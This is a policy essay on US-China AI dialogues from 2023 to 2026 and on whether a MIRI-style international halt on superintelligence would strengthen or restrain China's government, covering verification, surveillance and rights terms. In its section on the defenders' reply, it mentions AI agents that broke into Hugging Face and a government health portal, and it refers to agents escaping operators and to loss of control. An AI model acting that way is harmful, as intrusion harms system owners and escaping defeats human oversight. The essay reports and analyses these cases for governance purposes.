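The first agreement was the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. They agreed that AI should be "designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, quotes the line in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of Chinese statements.

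The Bletchley Declaration also recognizes that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed," in a list that includes transparency and bias mitigation, but it doesn't assign that task to anyone in particular. A Chinese lawyer who quoted the declaration would have nothing as definite as Principle VII to cite, and no review meeting to send her evidence to. In his speech, China's delegate, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui, instead stressed the right of every country, whatever its size, to develop and use AI.

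Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The White House said Biden also raised abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

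In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This commitment on AI required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning anything else, and there was no verification. According to the Chinese account, Xi also used the meeting to warn Washington not to challenge four "red lines," one of which was democracy and human rights.

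### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covers beef, poultry, soybeans and 200 Boeing aircraft but mentions neither AI nor human rights. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two countries' leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), published on the State Council's website.

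The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. The Commerce Ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue because they already lead the trade talks. Xi then arrived for a state visit, and each government published its own list of results.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' lists. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," and the State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." Both said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026," while the State Council said "in November 2026."

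The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial," which he thinks makes the technology sound fake. The White House reported that both countries had agreed to use his term instead. When asked, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and Chinese officials kept writing "AI." The disagreement is silly, but it shows a weakness in the 2026 arrangement, which let each government write what it liked. Delegates at Helsinki fought over the punctuation of a clause because a single text would bind them all.

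On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep "human judgment firmly in command," as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centers.

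Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought some limits on AI would be good, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's (2026) report on the Hong Kong site HK01, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

The next day Bessent announced something more specific on CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions he gave. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes." In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." These promises are quite different, since a drone's choice of target is a military decision but not a major operation.

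No text shows which version the leaders meant. The understanding was in none of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control" and does not mention armed forces. The understanding covers more than the Lima sentence did, but the Lima sentence gave both governments a published text about a particular kind of weapon.

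The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November and that officials had been preparing the agenda online and in person. It is unconfirmed whether the session took place or produced anything. The leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, according to the same site's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

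### What the agreements contain about citizens

| Agreement | Form | On citizens' rights |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Joint declaration | Protection of human rights "needs to be addressed" |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate statements | Nothing agreed |
| Lima, November 2024 | A sentence on nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Officials' remarks on AI | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two separate texts | Nothing in either AI clause |
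| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Nothing in his account |

The bilateral agreements between the United States and China therefore contain little, though not necessarily because Beijing refused more. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in February 2025 it signed a statement at the Paris AI summit that called for AI to be "human rights based." The United States declined to sign the Paris statement. Chinese diplomats will accept such language when it is general enough, but there is no sign that American negotiators asked for any in 2026.

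The AI talks are also a poor explanation for American silence on human rights. In 2023 the White House reported an agreement to discuss AI and a complaint about Xinjiang in the same document. The May 2026 summit fact sheet had no such complaint, but it did not mention AI either and was mostly about exports. A new president with other priorities explains the change better than fear of losing a dialogue that had not yet begun. A fact sheet is publicity for a summit rather than a record of it, so Trump may have raised prisoners' cases in private.

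The word "respect" in the September text deserves more attention from critics than it has had. In May the White House described the relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity." In September this became "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). When Chinese officials speak of mutual respect between countries, they normally include respect for each other's political systems. China's Commerce Ministry had used the longer formula that week, crediting the trade talks to "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation," according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Nixon accepted the phrase "peaceful coexistence" from Brezhnev in 1972, but Western negotiators kept it out of the Final Act.

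The White House did not define "respect," and it did not adopt "peaceful coexistence." In his November speech, Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" and did not mention "respect," though he may have meant nothing by the omission. A Chinese diplomat could still quote the word the next time an American raises a prisoner's case. But the word comes from a general description of the relationship, not from the clause on AI, which would work just as well without that description.

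### How Beijing presented the talks

Chinese leaders advertised their AI agreements only mildly. They would presumably have advertised them more if they thought the agreements made their own people more willing to accept their rule.

After the September visit, 深圳新闻网's *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026), a commentary for domestic readers, went through the eight results that Xinhua had announced. The first was a description of the relationship between China and the United States, and the commentator was pleased that it went further than the one agreed in May. The AI dialogue was seventh, between joint drug arrests and a pair of giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The commentator called talks between the two leading AI powers a blessing for humanity and said no more about them. None of the eight results concerned the rights of citizens.

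Official media gave more weight to the meetings themselves. In May, *Chinese, US leaders reach key consensus in Beijing* (Cao, 2026) reported Xi's satisfaction with a "historic and landmark" visit. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that an important part of the talks had been Trump's repeated statement that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The Global Times article gave one sentence to Xi's remark on AI.

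The other theme was that Washington needed the talks more than Beijing did. Asia Times (2026) reported that over the summer, state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared China was getting ahead. The South China Morning Post reported that a *People's Daily* commentary in June warned against an "AI Iron Curtain." In September, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

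The coverage therefore presents China to its domestic readers as a responsible great power that America has to consult. This is a claim about international standing, which officials may hope will also raise the government's legitimacy at home. But the English-language articles in *Global Times* and bulletins from Xinhua are written mainly for foreigners, and nobody has published a survey showing whether Chinese citizens noticed the AI dialogue.

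### The objections

Critics of these agreements are often making different complaints, and an answer to one does nothing for another.

Although some fear cheating, the 2026 agreements contain few promises to break, and those are vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither government has defined the "incident" it should report. A government could therefore hide an accident by deciding that it was too small to count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

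The understanding on military AI would be even harder to check, because satellites, which could count SALT I's missile silos, cannot show whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or approved it in half a second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports clear limits, worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine. He adds that the Chinese military has wanted AI precisely to decide faster than its enemies.

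President Trump made the agreements, but he also raises the objection about lost advantage. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters, as Xi went home, that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes." He thought America was ahead by a year or more and was "not looking to open it up." Earlier he had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a conspiracy to help China catch up. Chinese state media had meanwhile made the opposite accusation, calling similar warnings from Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, fearmongering designed to keep America in front.

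A third group suspects that the other government will act in bad faith, using the talks for something besides safety even if it never breaks a promise. Beijing could point to the chip restrictions of 16 November, which came between Bessent's speech on cooperation and the summit. He Weiwen, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told *Global Times* that Washington would have to deal with the negative factors it had introduced. Bessent justified keeping the American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Each suspicion has some basis, but export controls are a public policy that predates the dialogue, and nobody promised to give them up.

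### Who makes the legitimacy charge

Very few people have publicly objected to the AI talks on the grounds that they would legitimize the Chinese government. VOA and AFP, the French news agency, quoted eight outside experts on the autumn talks, from places such as Brookings, Georgetown and the Council on Foreign Relations. They disagreed about how much the talks could achieve, but none of them made this objection. The sample is biased, because reporters covering an AI hotline call specialists in technology and security. An exiled Chinese dissident or a researcher on Xinjiang might have raised the objection.

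The objection that AI agreements legitimize authoritarian governments came closest to being made in October 2023, over Britain's decision to invite China to the AI summit at Bletchley. Liz Truss, the former prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation and wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Her objection was mostly about bad faith. In the passages newspapers quoted, she worried more about how China would use AI than about how attending the summit would help China's rulers.

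Human-rights organizations also criticized the summit, but for a different reason. More than a hundred groups, including Amnesty International, signed an open letter to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity because governments and large companies would meet behind closed doors while the workers and communities most affected by AI were left out. This objection applies to the British government as much as to the Chinese government.

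Commentary on the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit made a related but milder charge. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) observed that the White House had adopted Xi's phrase "strategic stability" and took this as evidence that Washington was accepting his framing. The headline of Mulrenan's article for the International Bar Association, *Xi-Trump summit suggests parity between the 'great powers'* (2026), makes a similar point. Both pieces concern standing, which is only the first step in the critics' argument, and AI was a minor subject at the summit.

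The ceremonies are better evidence for the charge that AI agreements legitimize China's government, and George Ball made a similar complaint in 1975 when he objected to drinking toasts over a divided Europe. In September Trump met Xi at an air base outside Washington. In November Xi went to Shenzhen airport to meet Trump, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and Trump called him a great president of China. But the two men had already met twice that year, mostly to discuss trade, and would have met in Shenzhen without an AI dialogue because China was hosting a regional summit there.

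The charge of legitimizing an authoritarian government caused an outcry in 1975 but has rarely been made against the AI agreements with China, most likely because China has little standing left to gain from them. The AI dialogue is a small addition to a long-established and very large trading relationship, while the Helsinki summit was a much bigger prize for Moscow. American politics has also changed. Cold War critics had the support of millions of voters with relatives in Eastern Europe, while the loudest American critics of China now talk about losing the AI race.

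Few people have made this charge. It could still be right, but nobody has explained publicly how these agreements would strengthen the regime. A critic who tried might start with law enforcement cooperation rather than the AI clauses. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' cooperation in returning illegal immigrants to China and fighting online fraud. There is no evidence that dissidents were among those returned. But an exile in California has more reason to worry about deportation flights than about a hotline, and police and intelligence cooperation that developed alongside Libya's weapons deal harmed Gaddafi's opponents.

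The AI talks could develop a similar problem. Xi told Trump in September that their countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI," and AFP listed mass surveillance among the possible flashpoints. Chinese regulations already require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values." If negotiators ever define misuse, the definition could cover an engineered virus or a chatbot that describes the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. It would be much easier to argue about the definition before they agree on a text.

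### The reply

Those who favor talks mostly answer that the danger is real and that the agreements require little of the governments that sign them. Their best example is from the summer of 2026, when agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would have happened if the agents had entered sensitive Chinese systems instead. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither government had a clear way to convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. He thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command systems, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

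This argument does not depend on trusting the Chinese government. A country that receives a warning can check part of it against its own networks, and it loses little if the warning is false. The worry about lost advantage is also partly answered, because a country can report that an agent has escaped without revealing how anyone built it. Triolo concedes that the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, reverses Trump's argument and suggests that confidence in the American lead left Trump free to approve the talks.

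MIRI addresses the suspicion of bad faith by quoting Chinese officials. In July 2026, for example, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" of AI. Such statements are easy to make, and MIRI selected them to encourage an agreement. Still, they weaken the claim that Beijing regards the whole subject as an American trick, since Xi made this one at a conference in Shanghai and Xinhua published it.

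The defenders expect modest results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that relations with China allow, though he sees some value in them for building confidence. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

Defenders of AI agreements with China have said little about legitimacy, because hardly anyone has asked them about it. Sunak came closest in a speech in October 2023. He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded and said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" that did not at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Like Kissinger in his first reply to the critics of détente, he did not address how the invitation would affect the Chinese government's standing at home.

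## What an AI survival pact would strengthen or restrain inside an authoritarian state

The agreements of 2026 require so little of the Chinese government that they can hardly change how it treats anyone. A pact that stopped dangerous AI would require much more. Officials would have to find the computers, monitor what people do with them, and question the scientists who know how to build the most powerful systems, and in China the state would do much of this work.

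*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such a pact by researchers at MIRI, with fifteen articles and commentary. It would halt the development of superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The researchers admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

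The table compares the MIRI draft with two alternatives. The first is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing promised in September 2026. The second, a halt with rights terms, adds five terms to the MIRI draft: a general promise like Principle VII, a ban on using the pact's monitoring for any other purpose, protection for people who criticize AI, a duty to publish the text at home, and a place for these terms on the agenda of review conferences.

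| Clause | Incident channel | MIRI halt | Halt with rights terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Warn the other government of an accident | No AI training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² | Same |
| Who decides | Each government | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | Same |
| Monitoring | None | Inspectors and cameras wherever there are more than 16 top AI chips | Same, but only to enforce the AI limits |
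| Research | No limits | No work that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification | Same, but criticism of AI is protected |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | No retaliation; offers of asylum | Same, and covers reports of misused monitoring |
| Review | Further talks | A conference every three years | Same, with rights on the agenda |
| Duration | Not stated | Unlimited, with a year's notice to leave | Same |

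The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps) to train its V3 model, so companies had already passed the ban's threshold by 2025. The chips in question are Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, and sixteen cost about $500,000 that year.

The MIRI draft forbids governments from imprisoning or harassing people who report violations, and it requires them to punish people who do forbidden research. Both terms govern how a state treats its own citizens, so the draft is not quite a thin pact. However, neither term would help the lawyer jailed for publishing the names of political prisoners.

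### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues list "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the drawbacks of their plan. They concede that a government could abuse centralized AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers.

Their main answer is that the race to superintelligence is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology, and perhaps nobody could ever remove them. A halt would prevent this and give societies time to set up institutions that could govern the technology.

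This is a good reply to someone who prefers the race, but not to someone who prefers the halt with rights terms, which would prevent the same superintelligence.

Their other answer is that governments already have many of these powers. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Scher and colleagues expect narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control to limit abuse of any new powers. But the US examples come from a country with independent courts and newspapers. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention that in 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb and then dropped the case, something a Chinese editor could not expect.

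### Monitoring computers and people

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor data centers rather than phones. Governments would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 top AI chips into declared sites and would update a register of those chips every 90 days.

Critics of chip regulation fear that monitoring would spread to household devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers them with an estimate from Plan A, a rival proposal for a US-Chinese agreement. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and even the Chinese government couldn't secretly link that many.

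That estimate depends on how efficient training is. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower the limit of 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually they would have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

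They therefore propose to stop the research that makes training more efficient. A weaker ban on research would require more intrusive monitoring of computers, so someone who wants to protect citizens has to choose between the dangers of the ban and the dangers of the monitoring.

The research ban would also require governments to track people. Under Article IX, each government would have an agency to identify researchers working near forbidden subjects, with the power to penalize them. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top conferences and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency that tracked only the 5,000 would be much less dangerous than one that tracked everyone with basic technical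 knowledge.

Articles IX and X of the pact conflict over researchers' privacy. Article IX requires the technical staff to protect it in their reports, but Article X requires them to give Washington and Beijing everything they receive, unfiltered. It is therefore unclear whether Beijing would receive the full notes of an interview with a Chinese AI scientist who has emigrated to Toronto.

Enforcing a pact would probably also strengthen the Communist Party's control over Chinese companies and local officials. Local governments have often protected favored companies from regulators. When some of them hid industrial pollution in the 2010s, Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed them. If Beijing had to prove that no Chinese company was violating the pact, it might send inspectors again, and it could use the party committees that already exist inside technology companies.

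### A license to censor

Article VIII bars governments from allowing anyone to teach or publish prohibited research. The prohibition is meant to cover only work that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the pact harder to verify. Medical AI, robotics and other specialized uses stay legal.

Chinese prosecutors would apply the ban through Chinese law, though, and could read it broadly. They might charge an engineer with undermining verification for explaining online how to fool a data center's cameras, even if the cameras belonged to the police.

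Chinese censors don't need a treaty to delete such a post. The pact would make more difference to the response abroad. A Western diplomat would find it harder to object to the engineer's conviction, because her own government had asked Beijing to pass the law behind it.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, might reduce this risk. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep developing AI slowly, over perhaps a decade. In response, Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for making research fully open, so that people can learn which work is dangerous and stop doing it. Censors would find a rule requiring scientists to publish less useful than one forbidding it. But a slowdown would eventually let much more powerful systems reach every government, including repressive ones.

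### The surveillance a halt would leave alone

The Chinese police already use AI, and there is some evidence that it works. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China, reported by news sources from 2014 to 2020, with records of about three million government contracts. Of these contracts, 28,023 were public-security contracts with companies that make facial-recognition AI.

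Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture, the level of government below a province, had roughly 18 more incidents of unrest (one standard deviation), police signed about 0.7 more contracts the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest they could predict from the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people at home but has no other obvious effect on whether police buy software. This gave estimates of 0.35 to 0.38, but the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24. The effect seems real, but its size is uncertain.

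They also found that, in weather that usually favors protest, prefectures whose police had already accumulated more AI had less unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that police use mattered rather than local wealth. Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer officers and moved toward skilled desk jobs.

The companies benefited too. Two years after winning their first police contract following unrest, they had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and were three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, but caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI. The study counts reported unrest, so a prefecture that became better at hiding protests would look calmer.

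The MIRI halt would do almost nothing to restrain AI surveillance. It encourages specialized AI and lets governments keep running existing models. Inspectors would check whether chips were training a forbidden system, not whether police were using them for facial recognition. Governments could also ask for less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which would surely include police data centers.

The draft might even help the police get better equipment. Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between members would have a "presumption of approval," although the United States now restricts such sales to China. Washington could probably keep its export controls, but Beijing would have a new argument against them. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering reluctant countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those uses would include facial recognition, so such help can entrench a regime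 without improving anyone's opinion of it.

### Two seats on the council

China would also gain more standing from the MIRI halt than from any summit in 2026. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Other governments could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Membership would have no time limit.

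One article would give Beijing direct power over other countries' laboratories. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. If Beijing wanted to punish Norway again, as it did over Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Prize, it could stop a Norwegian university from training a medium-sized model.

Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments don't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound without being a formal member, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chinese government would then sit on the council that oversees inspections of Taiwanese factories.

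The United States might also come to want the Chinese government to survive, as George H. W. Bush wanted the Soviet Union to hold together in 1991. Nobody would want a civil war around data centers that could train a superintelligence. But chips are easier to disable than warheads. The draft allows devices that would let the council switch chips off remotely, and Scher and colleagues mention the option of giving each country a kill switch for the other's chips. If these worked, American officials would have less reason to fear a change of government in Beijing, though they would still worry about where the scientists went.

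The draft also would not oblige anyone to protect a regime from its own people. It allows members to attack facilities as a last resort but forbids them to use such attacks as a pretext for "regime change." That ban restricts foreign armies and does not mention revolutions. It might still reassure a dictator who remembers how NATO airstrikes helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

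### What could restrain the regime

The limit on powerful systems is the most important restraint in the MIRI draft. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that AI will soon let governments repress their citizens "at unprecedented scale." Anthropic concludes that America must stay ahead of China, a position that serves its interests as an American AI company. But if the prediction is right, a halt would keep AI capable of this repression from both Chinese security services and American agencies.

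How much a halt would limit surveillance depends on when governments sign it. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit, and many were free to download. A halt signed several years later would leave the police with much better tools for reading messages and finding critics.

Inspections would restrain the regime less than one might expect from their number. A country could face up to 20 short-notice inspections a year and would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China could veto any on its own territory. China could also reject individual inspectors. The inspectors' job would be to examine computers, as the Americans' job at Votkinsk was to examine missiles.

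Contact between scientists could help less directly, since foreign colleagues notice when someone disappears. Scher and colleagues point to a center founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research and kept them in touch with scientists abroad. Interviews under Article IX would be less useful contact, because the researcher's own government could have an official in the room.

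The draft's whistleblower article comes closest to Principle VII and is in some ways stronger. It protects employees, officials, suppliers and their families from dismissal, prison, threats and travel restrictions, and requires other governments to offer them asylum. If a government arrested an engineer for revealing a hidden data center, she could cite the clause it had broken.

But as written, the article might put her in danger. The technical staff would have to protect her identity but also pass everything they learned to Beijing. If Beijing punished her anyway, the council would decide by consensus whether that was a violation, so the Chinese government could veto a finding against itself.

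### The Helsinki conditions

The Final Act helped dissidents because several things were true at once. The table shows which of them each design could supply in China.

| Condition | Incident channel | MIRI halt | Halt with rights terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text that citizens can quote | No | Only for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Publication at home | Each government's own summary | Likely, but not required | Required |
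| Regular review | Private talks | Yes, about AI | Yes, about AI and rights |
| Citizens able to organize | No | No | No |
| Outside sponsors | Few | Governments that need informants | Those governments and rights groups |
| A regime that wants approval | A little | Somewhat, but it also wants limits on its rival | Same, but it may reject the terms |

Rights terms would improve the first three conditions but do very little for the fourth. Chinese critics of AI have much less freedom than Yuri Orlov's group, which at least could work openly for some months and had foreign radio to carry its reports back into the Soviet Union.

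*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who criticized facial recognition in the city's subway in 2019. More recently she warned that a proposed national internet ID would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, police questioned a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera, and the public never learned what happened to him.

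Yaqiu Wang, a human-rights researcher, argues that the deeper problem is the lack of organizations. Since 2012 the government has crushed independent groups, imprisoned human-rights lawyers and silenced labor activists. People can complain online, but they have no unions, public-interest lawyers or investigative journalists to turn complaints into pressure. Surveillance also makes such groups harder to rebuild, because activists have to contact one another before they can act, and the state can watch them do it.

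Wang is an advocate and relies on a few examples, but the numbers in *AI-tocracy* support her last point. Lao could quote a rights clause, but that would not bring her any readers if censors removed the quotation within the hour.

The Chinese government tolerates some criticism of AI, including discussion of job losses and scams, especially when people present these as matters of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that AI taking over a worker's job did not entitle his company to fire him. If Beijing signed a halt, the danger of losing control of AI would become an official concern too. A Chinese scientist might then find it safer to say that a company was being reckless. This is a guess, and she would probably be less safe saying the same about the army.

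Wang also comes closer than most commentators on the 2026 talks to saying that the talks legitimize the regime. She cites a KPMG survey in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans, and she warns against treating the Chinese result as free consent. If American negotiators treat Beijing's priorities as the concerns of all Chinese people, she writes, they risk "reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices." HRF (2026), a statement by the Human Rights Foundation, endorses her article and says that censorship and repression must not be ignored for the sake of AI guardrails.

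Her warning also applies to definitions. According to Wang, Beijing regards ideological control and regime security as central to "AI safety." Negotiators could keep censorship out of the incident channel by listing the incidents that count, such as an AI system that escapes its operators or enters another country's networks. Such a list is probably the only protection the channel needs.

### Remedies, and whether Beijing would accept them

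A general rights clause is the easiest remedy to write, and Beijing might accept one, since it has signed AI declarations that mention human rights. But a vague clause could do harm if Western governments treated it as an achievement and stopped asking about prisoners, as they did when China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998. A clause with penalties or outside judges would be more useful, but Beijing would almost certainly reject it.

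A ban on using the monitoring for other purposes would be more useful than a general promise. It would forbid officials from giving inspection records, interview notes or lists of researchers to the political police. Beijing has its own reason to agree, since it will not want American inspectors to pass what they see to the CIA. The draft already requires inspectors to report only what concerns the pact. But foreigners could rarely tell whether Chinese officials had obeyed the ban inside China. Collecting less information would help, for example by interviewing only people who had worked on the largest models.

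Beijing would lose little by publishing the pact's text. The two governments would have to agree on one text in both languages, instead of issuing separate lists as they did in September 2026, and publish it where ordinary people could find it. Beijing would be more likely to refuse to publish inspection results. The published text would have limited value if censors deleted every discussion of it, though a lawyer could still cite it in court.

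Of the stronger terms, whistleblower protection has the best chance of being adopted, because verifying the pact depends on informants. Satellites can find a large data center but not a small team working on a new kind of AI. Sakharov argued that a closed society makes agreements harder to trust. American negotiators could use his argument to insist on protecting informants as a condition of verification, without mentioning human rights. They would need to exempt whistleblowers' names from the rule that Beijing sees everything, and let someone other than the accused government judge complaints of retaliation.

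Beijing would dislike this because it would see offers of asylum as an invitation to defect, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying informants could look that way too. If Beijing refused, Washington would have to decide whether it could verify the halt without informants. Giving up the protection would weaken the pact's safety as well as its effect on rights, so Washington has a reason to bargain harder for this term than for the others.

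The draft already includes review conferences. Beijing could accept them and still block any mention of rights in the formal agenda or the final document. Soviet diplomats did the same at Belgrade, but they could not stop Western delegates from naming prisoners. For review conferences to work as a remedy, democracies would have to use their speaking time to name prisoners and let human-rights groups supply the names, even if those groups were not admitted.

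An expiry date is more doubtful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. It recommends a halt for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out when it is safe to relax the limits. A fixed period would give democracies a regular occasion to ask for changes. But companies that expected the halt to end could prepare to race as soon as it did. And if both governments thought a lapse might kill everyone, a threat to let the halt lapse over a political prisoner would be hard to believe.

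Somebody would still have to decide when to end the pact. In *Alignment to Evil*, the blogger Tetraspace worries that governments would set the terms for ending it and that authoritarian ones would share in the decision. One compromise would be to keep the limits on AI in place until scientists judged them unnecessary, but make seats on the council renewable. China would probably refuse to risk its seat, and the United States might too.

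A low-key signing would reduce the gain in standing without reducing safety. Ministers could sign in a neutral city, without a state dinner or a statement about mutual respect. If Beijing wanted a summit, Western governments could ask for something in return, as they did before agreeing to a conference in Moscow. An incident channel would be easy to sign quietly, because officials could set it up by exchanging letters. A halt would be harder to keep quiet, because it would close some of the richest companies' main projects and put foreign inspectors in American data centers. Congress would debate it for months on television, and Xi would appear in most of the coverage whether or not he came to sign.

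## Whether a gain in legitimacy is a reason not to sign

Suppose the remedies only partly work, and a halt on dangerous AI leaves the Chinese government a little more secure than it would otherwise have been. The minister might still have been right to sign, even though the dissident was right about the consequences.

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit proposed a strict test for such cases in a 2010 book. He thinks governments may give up a good deal of justice for peace, but must never agree to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation (treating people as though they weren't human). He calls such an agreement a rotten compromise, and a single rotten clause is enough to condemn the rest. As Starr explains in *Cockroaches and Compromise*, the image behind this is of a cockroach that spoils the whole soup, unlike a fly that can be picked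 out of ointment.

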